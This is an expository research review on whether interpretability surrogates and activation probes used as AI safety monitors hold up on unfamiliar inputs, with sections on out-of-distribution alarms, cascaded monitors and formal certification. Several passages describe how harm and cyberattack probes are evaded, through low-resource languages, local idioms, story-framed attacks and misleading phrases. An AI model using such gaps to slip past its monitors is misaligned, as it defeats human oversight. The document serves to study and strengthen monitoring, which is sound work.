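The frozen dictionaries keep an autoencoder's directions and replace only its encoder, so recovery should rise sharply if the encoder is the main problem. In most cases it stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own learned directions reached 0.75 to 0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder's learned directions are the main problem.

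Top-K was a partial exception. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and solving for each input with those directions gave a recovery of 0.87 on withheld combinations. But only about half of the features that Top-K's own encoder selected were active, so the encoder seems to have been the weaker part here.

A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the encoder in a version with three features and two dimensions. The larger encoder reconstructed the familiar pairs almost perfectly, but it assigned every activation from the withheld pair to a combination it had seen in training, with no sign that the pair was new.

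With 5,000 features, neither the autoencoders nor sparse coding learned good directions. Top-K selected about ten features per input, which is the correct number, but only 3% of those were the right features. Sparse coding still worked almost perfectly when given the true directions, so the problem remained solvable in principle. But the experiment used only 5,000 training examples, and each feature was active in about ten of them. The test with more data covered only 100 features, so some of the failure at larger sizes may be due to too few examples.

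Solving for each input also takes a lot of computation. FISTA typically takes 100 to 300 rounds, and each round needs about as much computation as two passes through an SAE's encoder. At 200 rounds, reading one activation takes roughly 400 times as much computation as one encoder pass. That may be acceptable for studying a few thousand prompts, but it would be a serious drawback for a monitor that reads every token. The method also needs accurate directions, a suitable λ and inputs with few active features. Of these, only a suitable λ is easy to arrange.

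### From artificial features to trained models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse coding on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents. Average accuracy over eight text-classification tasks was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a Top-K autoencoder. This shows that sparse coding can run at that size, but the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. According to the researchers, no public natural-language benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts, so the central result remains untested on natural language.

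The artificial data also had convenient properties that real activations may lack. Random directions are likely to satisfy restricted isometry, whereas a trained model may give related concepts similar directions. Shi and colleagues note that applying a recovery guarantee to a trained network requires checking that the network meets the guarantee's conditions. They also describe features that aren't represented by single directions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

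Learning the right directions may require seeing the combinations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a theorem about when data determine a dictionary. If the data include every combination of features, any equally efficient alternative dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe an input. But there are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 features out of 10,000, so no fit set could contain them all. With fewer combinations, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, though learning may still succeed.

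Vision models are easier to test because researchers can generate images with any combination of shape, colour and position. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports that linear probes trained on 10% of the combinations did better on other combinations when the model's activations were closer to a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that even nonlinear probes on pretrained models struggled with unseen combinations, but improved as the training combinations became more varied. Sampling more combinations therefore seems to help, even when the sample can't include them all.

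High accuracy on familiar data doesn't reliably show which models have this structure. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a simulation in which a linear probe could read two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random, untrained network about 100 units wide. Trained networks did no better on that measure, but they did better when the probes had to work outside their training range. Random networks matched them there only at much larger widths.

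### Harmful requests in unfamiliar languages

For language models, the closest tests on real activations combine a familiar concept with an unfamiliar language. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes for harmful requests on English prompts, then tested them on translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. In the hard condition, they resembled harmful requests in their wording. These are some of the AUROCs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

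| Language | Easy condition | Hard condition |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In the hard condition, the probe performed close to chance in Amharic. Judging by the easy condition alone, it would seem to work in every language. Aziz and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from a study of 23 languages, using harmless prompts that were easy to tell apart from harmful ones. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed the same pattern across the two conditions.

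Poor translation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar translation quality scores, but AUROC fell by 0.208 between the two conditions in Telugu and by only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The two conditions also differed in their harmful prompts and in the layers probed, so the harmless prompts may not account for the entire drop.

The size of the problem seems to vary. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that the performance of toxic-text classifiers built on dictionary latents declined only moderately when they were transferred from English to other languages, but all five languages in the study are widely used. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined four African languages and found that the supposedly universal refusal direction failed when harmful prompts used local expressions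 instead of literal translations.

None of these experiments shows that superposition caused the failures. The model itself may represent harm only weakly in Amharic. If so, no way of reading its activations would help much. Kramár and colleagues similarly note, about format, that language models themselves have trouble with very long prompts and conversations of several turns. Training a new probe on Amharic prompts would help separate the explanations, as training on the test datasets did for deception probes in Yoo and Skapars's experiment.

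## Can a surrogate tell when an input lies outside its coverage?

The probe that failed on Amharic prompts still gave each of them an ordinary score. To notice such a failure without labelled Amharic prompts, a developer needs a second score that rises when an input is unlike the data used to fit the probe. The developer can then flag inputs that score above a threshold. Researchers have tried several such scores, which differ in what they require and which inputs they miss.

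### Marking the filled-in transitions

Of the surrogates, an extracted automaton needs the least computation to detect an input outside its coverage. Its table shows which pairs of state and symbol appear in the recordings, so a researcher can mark the other entries when filling them in. Checking for a mark takes one lookup per symbol. Replay scores for agent automata work this way, so they don't flag a harmful trace if all its pairs appear in the recordings.

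With natural language, the alarm would also go off too often, because many ordinary sentences contain a rare word whose rows are mostly empty.

Probes and dictionaries take continuous activations as input, so they have no table in which unseen inputs could be marked. A new activation almost never exactly matches a recorded one, so a check for inputs outside coverage has to measure how unusual the activation is.

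### Leftover reconstruction error

The obvious way to tell whether an input lies outside a sparse dictionary's coverage is to measure the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. This takes one pass through the encoder and decoder. It works only if a dictionary trained to reconstruct familiar activations reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that reconstruction error can fail to flag inputs far from the training data. Suppose every training point has two equal coordinates, anywhere from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). An autoencoder with a single linear latent can copy them all by storing each point's position along the diagonal. It copies (1, −1) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2, so an alarm based on that error would catch the point. But it copies (1000, 1000) perfectly,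 because that point is on the same diagonal and training set no limit on how far along it a point may lie. Bouman and Heskes prove that every linear autoencoder of this kind has points with zero error at any distance from the data.

Most modern autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Beyond the edge of the data, units may stop switching on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear one. On two-dimensional test data, Bouman and Heskes found regions well outside the training points where the error was lower than in much of the region those points occupied. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly avoided this. But when the data formed two clusters, these networks still had a strip of low error in the empty space between the clusters.

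The researchers also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched its two-dimensional code for points with low reconstruction error. One point produced an image that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of only 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. With 0s and 1s, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 on the training images.

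Bouman and Heskes found these images by searching for them, so the experiment shows that blind spots exist but not how often an ordinary input would land in one. The blind spots also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some appeared and disappeared during training. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots before relying on an autoencoder to flag inputs outside its coverage.

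Their autoencoders compress the data into a few numbers, whereas a sparse dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions. The mechanism can still apply, for example in a Top-K dictionary without bias terms. Multiplying an activation by 1,000 selects the same latents and multiplies the reconstruction by 1,000, so a perfect reconstruction stays perfect.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the leftover with a measure of how surprising the active latents are:

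energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ aᵢ × log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

Here s is the median leftover on the training data, aᵢ is the strength of latent i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it fires. A latent that fires half the time adds nothing. One that fires once in a thousand examples adds about 6.9 for each unit of strength. The second term could therefore catch an activation that the dictionary copies perfectly, provided it uses rare latents or common ones at unusual strength. (A latent that fires more than half the time lowers the score, so extreme values of very common latents could still get through.)

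Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a small language model trained on children's stories without typos. The score separated clean text from text with typos in 80% of the words almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), and did fairly well when only 20% of the words had typos (0.815). Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, were harder to classify. Using only the number of extra active latents, a detector distinguished jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3.1 8B from those that failed with 67.8% accuracy.

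### Distance from the fit set

Another measure ignores the surrogate and asks how far an activation lies from the fit set. Straight-line distance works poorly because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation in the fit set and Σ is its covariance matrix. In two dimensions, let u and v be the number of standard deviations by which an activation differs from the average on each axis, and let r be the correlation between the axes. The formula becomes:

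D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose r is 0.9, so the two features usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average. For (2, 2), D² is 0.8/0.19, which gives a distance of 2.1. For (2, −2), D² is 15.2/0.19, which gives 8.9. Each value is only moderately unusual on its own, but the second distance is much larger because a high value of one feature rarely occurs with a low value of the other.

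*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that needs less computation. It divides each dimension by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations between dimensions, so it gives both points a distance of 2.8 and would miss the unfamiliar combination. The full version has to invert Σ, which has about 16.8 million entries when there are 4,096 dimensions and has no inverse unless the fit set contains more examples than dimensions. The 231 role-play responses that Yoo and Skapars used would be far too few without some further assumption.

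In the typo experiment, Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than the energy score, with AUROCs of 0.762 and 0.982. Its main weakness is that it can only detect differences the network represents. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier wasn't trained to tell cats from dogs and its activations for the two overlapped.

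Large language models represent far more distinctions than that classifier, but Li and colleagues found a second problem that also affects large models. Most directions are irrelevant to any particular shift and add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But keeping the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect, and nobody can choose the best directions without examples of what they want to detect.

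### Comparing the active latents

A dictionary's latents can also be used to measure how far an input is from familiar data. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) ignore the reconstruction error and use only the latent activations. They trained Top-K dictionaries on four layers of an image classifier, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data. For each class and layer, they stored the average activation of every latent. For a new image, the method computes the cosine similarity at each layer between the image's latents and the stored averages for the class the classifier predicts. It flags the image if the mean of the four similarities is too low.

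They compared this with seven existing methods on two classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and the older ResNet-50. These are AUROCs for shifts in content, where the images show things outside the 1,000 classes:

| Test images | ViT, dictionary method | ViT, best other method | ResNet-50, dictionary method | ResNet-50, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight collections | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
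| Handwritten digits | 0.986 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Categories close to familiar ones (SSB-Hard) | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.643 | 0.725 |

The gain is clear on the ViT and negligible on ResNet-50. On both classifiers, the alarm detects handwritten digits well, since they look nothing like the photos in ImageNet, but it does much worse on categories that resemble familiar ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the ViT version accepted 26% of unfamiliar images on average and 84% of those in SSB-Hard.

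In style shifts, the images show familiar classes but are corrupted, taken under different camera conditions or rendered artistically. Here too, Karmacharya and colleagues report that their method had the best average on both classifiers. Corruption was easiest to detect in earlier layers, and artistic renderings in the final layer.

It is less clear that an alarm for style would be useful. In experiments by Olson and colleagues, classifiers built on dictionaries often worked on new styles, and an alarm on a sketch that the surrogate classifies correctly is a false alarm. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a model that handles mild changes in appearance is often better than one that flags them.

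The method needs a separate dictionary for each layer, and Karmacharya and colleagues tested it only on images. Using it on a language model would require a substitute for the class averages, because a language model has no fixed list of classes.

### Disagreement between seeds

Two surrogates can both fit the recorded rows of a lookup table but disagree on the missing one. Training several surrogates from different random seeds and comparing their answers might therefore reveal which answers come from a default rather than the recorded rows.

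Comparing copies trained from different seeds does not reveal whether an input lies outside a standard linear probe's coverage. The probe's training objective has a single minimum, so every seed leads to the same weights. Training each copy on a different random sample of the data would produce some disagreement, but every copy would still ignore any direction that never varied in the full training set. The copies can therefore agree about an input because they all miss what is new about it.

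More complex probes differ between seeds. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of their probes for Gemini and found that performance on shifted test data could vary substantially between copies. The copy that did best on validation data often performed well below the best copy on the test data. They used the copies to pick a good probe and did not test whether disagreement between them could flag inputs outside the probe's coverage.

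Li and colleagues object in principle to using disagreement between models to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that disagreement measures doubt about which familiar label to apply, and that it shrinks as the training set grows, even on inputs unlike any of the data. They approximated the range of plausible classifiers for three image classes and found that detection of images from other classes got worse with more training data.

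Dictionaries have a different problem, since their latents depend on the seed even for familiar activations. Comparing lists of active latents across seeds would constantly flag inputs, but comparing energy scores would rarely flag any, since Suresh and colleagues found those scores to be stable across seeds. Each extra dictionary also takes a lot of compute to train, while extra probes take very little.

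### Disagreement with the model

If a surrogate predicts the model's output, the most direct check is to run both and compare the outputs. On the 100,000 IOI prompts described earlier, this would have exposed all of the roughly 1,200 cases in which the hand-found circuit and GPT-2 chose different names. But the check requires a full run of the model on every input, which makes the surrogate unnecessary for predicting the model's answer. It is still useful to someone who wants to explain that answer with the circuit. Error nodes provide similar information about a dictionary, one prompt at a time.

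Matching outputs don't guarantee a correct explanation, as the two-node network in the first section showed.

A probe for deception or harm has no corresponding output to check it against, because a model's deceptive output isn't normally labeled as deceptive. The closest equivalent is a second monitor that works differently, such as a language model that reads the conversation.

### Two ways for an alarm to be wrong

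An alarm can go off on an unusual but harmless input, such as a recipe full of typos, or miss a dangerous input that looks ordinary. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) illustrates the second error. Its baseline is a guard model, which is a language model trained to flag unsafe conversations. Adding alarms based on Mahalanobis distance and on how improbable the text is raised the share of failures caught by 7 percentage points on average. But in some test sets, including insecure code and deception in function calls, no method caught even 20% of the cases. Mahalanobis distance helped most where the activations lay visibly apart from the guard model's usual range between safe and unsafe.

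When uncovered inputs are rare, even an accurate alarm will mostly be false. Suppose a monitor reads one million inputs, of which 100 are truly outside its coverage. The alarm catches 95% of those and goes off on 1% of the rest:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside coverage | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Covered | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, fewer than one in a hundred. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how rare the positive cases are.

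A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more uncovered inputs. In the experiment with typos in 80% of the words, an energy threshold two standard deviations above the mean caught 99.8% of the altered texts and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the clean ones. At three standard deviations, it caught 88.6%, with false alarms on 0.2%. With the invented numbers above, the stricter threshold would reduce false alarms from about 23,000 to about 2,000, but it would miss 11 of the 100 uncovered inputs. Real shifts are usually subtler than these typos, so they would probably be harder to detect.

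Requiring two alarms to agree could help more. If a second alarm had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 90 real and 100 false alarms would remain. But that independence is hard to get. The energy score and Mahalanobis distance were almost uncorrelated on text with few typos, but their correlation rose to 0.66 on text with many. Li and colleagues also found that combining distance with the classifier's confidence did not consistently improve on using just one of them.

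### Declining to answer

What counts as a tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what happens next. The simplest response is to abstain. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, called selective prediction: a system outputs its answer if a confidence score passes a threshold, and otherwise outputs nothing. Raising the threshold should reduce errors among the answers that remain, but it leaves more inputs unanswered. (This literature calls the share of inputs answered "coverage", a different meaning from the one used here.)

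Abstaining works only if the score is low when the answer is wrong. In 14 image classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a similar problem in answers that two language models gave with high confidence. Checking whether a model repeated its answer when asked again was no better than guessing at finding errors (AUROC about 0.51), because the models repeated their fabrications. Even the better signals raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points when the system rejected a fifth of the questions.

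Probes may be a useful supplement. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined a measure of a model's uncertainty with a probe trained to detect correct answers. Across four model families and three sets of questions, the combination generally gave a better trade-off than uncertainty alone. But the probe also has a fit set, so it falls back on its own default when questions are unfamiliar.

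### Passing the case on

A monitor for live traffic can rarely return no verdict, because someone still has to decide whether to allow the request. Developers therefore often send doubtful cases to a more expensive check. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for their cyberattack probe and sent only cases with scores between them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. They chose the thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

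In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a similar arrangement for conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. For language models that outperformed the probe, this typically gave the same performance with a half to a third of the computation. For instance, the combination matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model working alone while sending that model only 40% of the cases.

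The median was a sensible choice in these tests because half of the conversations were high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the classes. In live traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is high-stakes, the scores closest to the median would come from clearly ordinary conversations, so the rule would need a different centre.

There are better ways than ordinary confidence to decide which cases a small model should send to a larger one. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) used the small model's internal states and a prediction of the larger model's confidence, and sent up to 42.5% fewer cases than a rule based on ordinary confidence.

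All of these systems rely on uncertainty, which is a poor guide to coverage. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, while phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could make it miss a harmful request. A distance alarm could send such cases to a language model even when the probe's score is too extreme to count as uncertain. In the base-rate example, that would add about 10,000 cases per million, or 1% of traffic. Having a language model read them would take a modest amount of compute, but blocking all those users would be a serious problem.

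The second check also makes mistakes. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as part of a story. Their selected probe missed 42% of these attacks, and Flash missed 21% even though it read all of them. In McKenzie's tests, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

### Adding the case to the fit set

Once someone has checked and labelled a flagged input, it can be added to the fit set, and even a few new examples can help. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic conversations, and adding 32 examples from the test setting improved its performance. Keeping the synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real examples.

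Dangerous cases may be scarcer than that. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for dishonest answers. Having a language model write variations on the few real spam emails helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Writing ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the language model's style.

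When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on unfamiliar data, text messages instead of emails, the probes trained with the larger negative set caught about three percentage points less of the spam at a 1% false alarm rate than those trained on balanced data. Spam is also a simple concept for a modern model, so these results may not carry over to complex forms of misbehaviour.

Adding flagged cases extends coverage only to inputs that resemble them. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

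## What can be proved about inputs nobody tested?

A fit set can't include every input, so some researchers try to prove things about the inputs it leaves out. Any such proof needs an assumption that links the untested inputs to the tested ones, and its value depends mostly on whether that assumption holds for the inputs people worry about.

### Testing a random sample

The simplest assumption is that later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose a researcher finishes a surrogate, draws n fresh inputs at random from that source, and finds that the surrogate agrees with the model on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement were p, the chance of this would be at most e^(−np), as in the bound on agent traces. For p = 3/n, that is about 5%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n, or 0.1% after 3,000 tests.

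This works for any kind of surrogate and any size of model, because it relies only on the test results.

Now suppose the inputs shift. Some will be of kinds that the old source also produced, and these may become more common, by a factor of at most B. Others will be of kinds that it never produced, and these make up a share u of the new inputs. Disagreements in the first group can become at most B times as common as before. The tests give no information about the second group, so we have to allow for disagreement every time. This gives:

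new rate of disagreement ≤ B × 3/n + u

With 3,000 clean tests, a B of 50 and 2% of the new inputs uncovered, the bound is 50 × 0.1% + 2% = 7%. Ten times as many tests would lower it to 2.5%, but no number of tests could bring it below 2%.

The test results don't limit u, because two models could behave identically on everything the old source produces, and so give the same clean results, but differ on everything else. Only information about the new inputs can limit u. A company could estimate u and B from a log of recent prompts, but not for an attack it has never seen.

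B can be a problem too, since attackers tend to reuse what works. If a type of prompt made up one in 10 million of the old inputs and makes up one in 100 of the new ones, B is at least 100,000. The bound from 3,000 tests is then far above 100%, so it is useless. Bringing the first term down to 5% would take six million clean tests.

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a similar bound for rules learned from data. They point out that the bound fails when the new data include points that never occurred in training. They think most cases that matter in practice are like this.

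### Rules that use few features

Their main theorem avoids this problem by using only a small part of each input. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. Every photo with a yellow pixel there is uncovered, so the bound above allows a wrong answer on all of them, even though no sensible rule for telling cats from dogs depends on that pixel.

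The theorem assumes that the correct rule depends on at most k of an input's n features, and it considers learned rules with the same limit. Given enough training examples, it is very likely that every such rule that fits them all will have an error rate of at most ε on new data, as long as the new data match the training data on the features that either the learned rule or the correct rule uses. All other features can change in any way. The number of examples it takes is roughly proportional to:

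(d + k log n) / ε

Here d measures how flexible the rules are for a fixed choice of k features. The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter. It grows slowly with the number of features, since going from 100 to 10,000 only doubles log n.

The proof adds one step to the standard theory. The chance that the two rules disagree depends only on the features they use, so if those features have the same distribution in the new data, that chance stays the same.

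Matching only on the features the correct rule uses isn't enough. A learned rule might give the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer otherwise. It would be perfect in training and wrong on every photo with a yellow pixel.

The new data must also match the training data in which features occur together. In the earlier deception probe example, deception always came with a flat denial in training. If the new data contain deception without denials and denials without deception, each feature may be as common as before, but the probe can no longer separate the classes.

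The "correct rule" for a circuit or an automaton is whatever the model does, while for a probe it is whatever makes a reply deceptive or a request harmful.

| Condition | Can a researcher check it? |
|---|---|
| The surrogate uses few features | Yes, by inspecting the surrogate |
| The surrogate fits its training examples | Yes |
| New data match on the surrogate's features | Yes, given a sample of new inputs, though combinations of many features take a large sample |
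| The correct rule uses few features | No |
| New data match on the correct rule's features | No, because nobody knows which features those are |

A large language model probably doesn't depend on only a few features of its input, so the fourth condition may be false for circuits. The condition is more plausible for a probe. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for rules that use a few directions instead of a few features, and a linear probe uses only one direction. However, the number of examples needed in that version grows with the dimension of the activations, which is often in the thousands.

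Aaronson and colleagues encountered the case in the last row when they trained classifiers on census data from California to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on Texas. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% when the classifier used about 100 of the 711 available columns, and fell to 77.3% when it used nearly all of them. On held-out Californians, accuracy stayed close to 87.6% over that range, so testing on familiar data would not have shown which classifier to prefer. The result fits the theory, but they note that it doesn't verify the theorem's condition, because they compared the two states one column at a time and don't know which columns the true rule uses.

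### Agreement around a tested input

A different kind of proof covers every input in a small region, without assuming how often each one occurs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a circuit stays close to its model on every image within a small distance of any of three test images.

The method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and two sets of outputs. A program called a verifier then calculates limits on how far the two sets of outputs can differ as every pixel varies within a fixed range. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases. To find a circuit, the method starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the outputs still differ by no more than a set tolerance.

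Ordinary circuits come from the same procedure, except that it compares the outputs only on the three images. Hadad and colleagues then used the verifier to check how many of these circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Images | Components in the model | Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary circuits that pass | Average size, ordinary → certified | Time per certified circuit |
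|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.010 | 19% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photos | 72 filters | 0.015 | 47% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway views | 8 filters | 0.005 | 10% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits pass by construction, and most are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. But the regions are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image, and a person would probably not notice it. The tolerance is also generous, since for digits and photos the correct answer's logit may differ by 2, which can be enough to change the predicted class.

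Certifying a circuit over a larger region soon requires keeping nearly the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues raised the allowed change for digits from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. At 0.01, the runway circuits kept 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit certified over a region large enough to include a real distribution shift might therefore be no simpler than the full network.

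The method can also certify that a circuit stays within the tolerance whichever values replace the omitted components, provided the model would produce those values on some input in the region. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed. Certification removes much of the arbitrariness of choosing one substitute, but again only for values the omitted components produce near the test images.

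Verifiers limit how far this can scale. The digit model has about 10,000 parameters, and exact verification can take exponentially longer as networks grow. The approach also suits text less well, because changing a word replaces one token with another, and there may be nothing meaningful in between.

### Stability when the examples change

A circuit also depends on the examples that researchers happened to use when looking for it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a few changes to those examples would make little difference. Their method works with any procedure for finding circuits:

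1. Delete each example with a fixed probability q, and find a circuit using the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than, say, 95% of the circuits. Exclude it if it is missing from more than 95%. In all other cases, abstain, which also leaves the component out.

Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. The random deletions remove all the edited examples in a fraction q^r of the runs, so those runs find the same circuit as before. The edits can therefore affect at most a fraction 1 − q^r of the runs. A component with more than 95% of the votes keeps its majority if 0.95 − (1 − q^r) is at least 0.5, that is, if q^r is at least 0.55.

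For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used a q of 0.6. Since 0.6² is 0.36, the guarantee covers only one edit to a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 small, they deleted a much larger share of the data, and the guarantee covers between 8 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. But covering 59 edits requires a q of 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run and none in more than a third of the runs.

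The proof also establishes slightly less than the theorem states. It shows that a component keeps its majority after the edits, but this majority may fall below 95%, in which case the method would abstain and drop the component.

Anani and colleagues measured how often each class's circuit gave the right answer on images of that class, not how often it agreed with the model. On a collection of photos chosen to fool classifiers, ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time, ordinary circuits 60%, and certified circuits 94%. They conclude that certified circuits capture the concept and leave out misleading cues. They may be right, but the certified circuits must disagree with the model on at least 87% of these photos, so they would be poor surrogates for predicting its answers. A circuit could also score 100% by naming its own class every time, because it is tested only on images of that class.

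The certificate is still useful for ruling out circuits that are accidents of one or two examples. It also takes little computation. By reusing calculations between runs, Anani and colleagues completed 1,000 runs in 2.4 times the time one run takes. However, a distribution shift replaces far more of the data than the guarantee covers. In their experiments, circuits rediscovered on shifted images usually resembled the originals more closely with their method than without it, but the theorem doesn't imply this.

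### Checking an automaton and replaying the result

Computer scientists have exact methods for checking what an automaton can do on strings of any length. A researcher can extract an automaton from a network, search it for violations of some property, and run the network on any string that causes one. If the network also violates the property on that string, the violation is real, even if the automaton is inaccurate on other strings.

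In an early study, *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) left out this safeguard. They looked for small edits to a string that changed a network's classification but not an automaton's, and treated the automaton's as correct. When the correct automaton is unknown, they propose using an extracted one. But if the network and the extracted automaton disagree, the automaton may be wrong.

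Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, replay the violations. Their networks classify sequences of numbers, such as prices that are rising or falling. The automata have a handful of states and one or two registers, which store earlier numbers for comparison. The property is robustness, meaning that a small change to a sequence should not change its label. The procedure is:

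1. Learn an automaton from the network's labels on sample sequences.
2. Compare the two on 600 fresh sequences. If they disagree on more than 30, reject the automaton.
3. For each sequence on which they agree, search for a nearby sequence that changes the automaton's label. This search is exact.
4. Run the network on any such sequence. If its label changes too, report a violation.
5. If step 2 or step 4 showed the automaton to be wrong, add the cases to the sample and start again, for up to ten rounds.

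Hong and colleagues ran this on 19 small tasks, each with two networks and five measures of distance. Of the 190 runs, 142 ended with a confirmed violation, 38 with an accepted automaton, and 10 without a conclusion. The replay also discarded 1,837 sequences that changed the automaton's label but not the network's, and that would otherwise have looked like faults in the network.

A confirmed violation isn't always a mistake. For example, one task is to recognise strings of the form ababab, where changing a letter should change the label.

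Each accepted automaton comes with a statistical guarantee. With 90% confidence, at least 89.5% of sequences from the same source get the same label from the automaton and the network, and have no nearby sequence that changes the automaton's label. The guarantee assumes a single round. Over ten rounds, the chances of error could add up to 100%, and Hong and colleagues' correction for this would take about 460 more samples per round. They also stress that the robustness guarantee applies to the automaton. The network may still change its label on a nearby sequence where the automaton does not.

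### When finding no violation proves something

Finding no violation in the search proves something about the network only if there is a limit on how far the automaton and the network can differ. Suppose both give each string a danger score. If the automaton's score never exceeds 0.7 on strings of up to 20 tokens, and the network's score is always within 0.1 of it on those strings, then the network's score never exceeds 0.8 on them.

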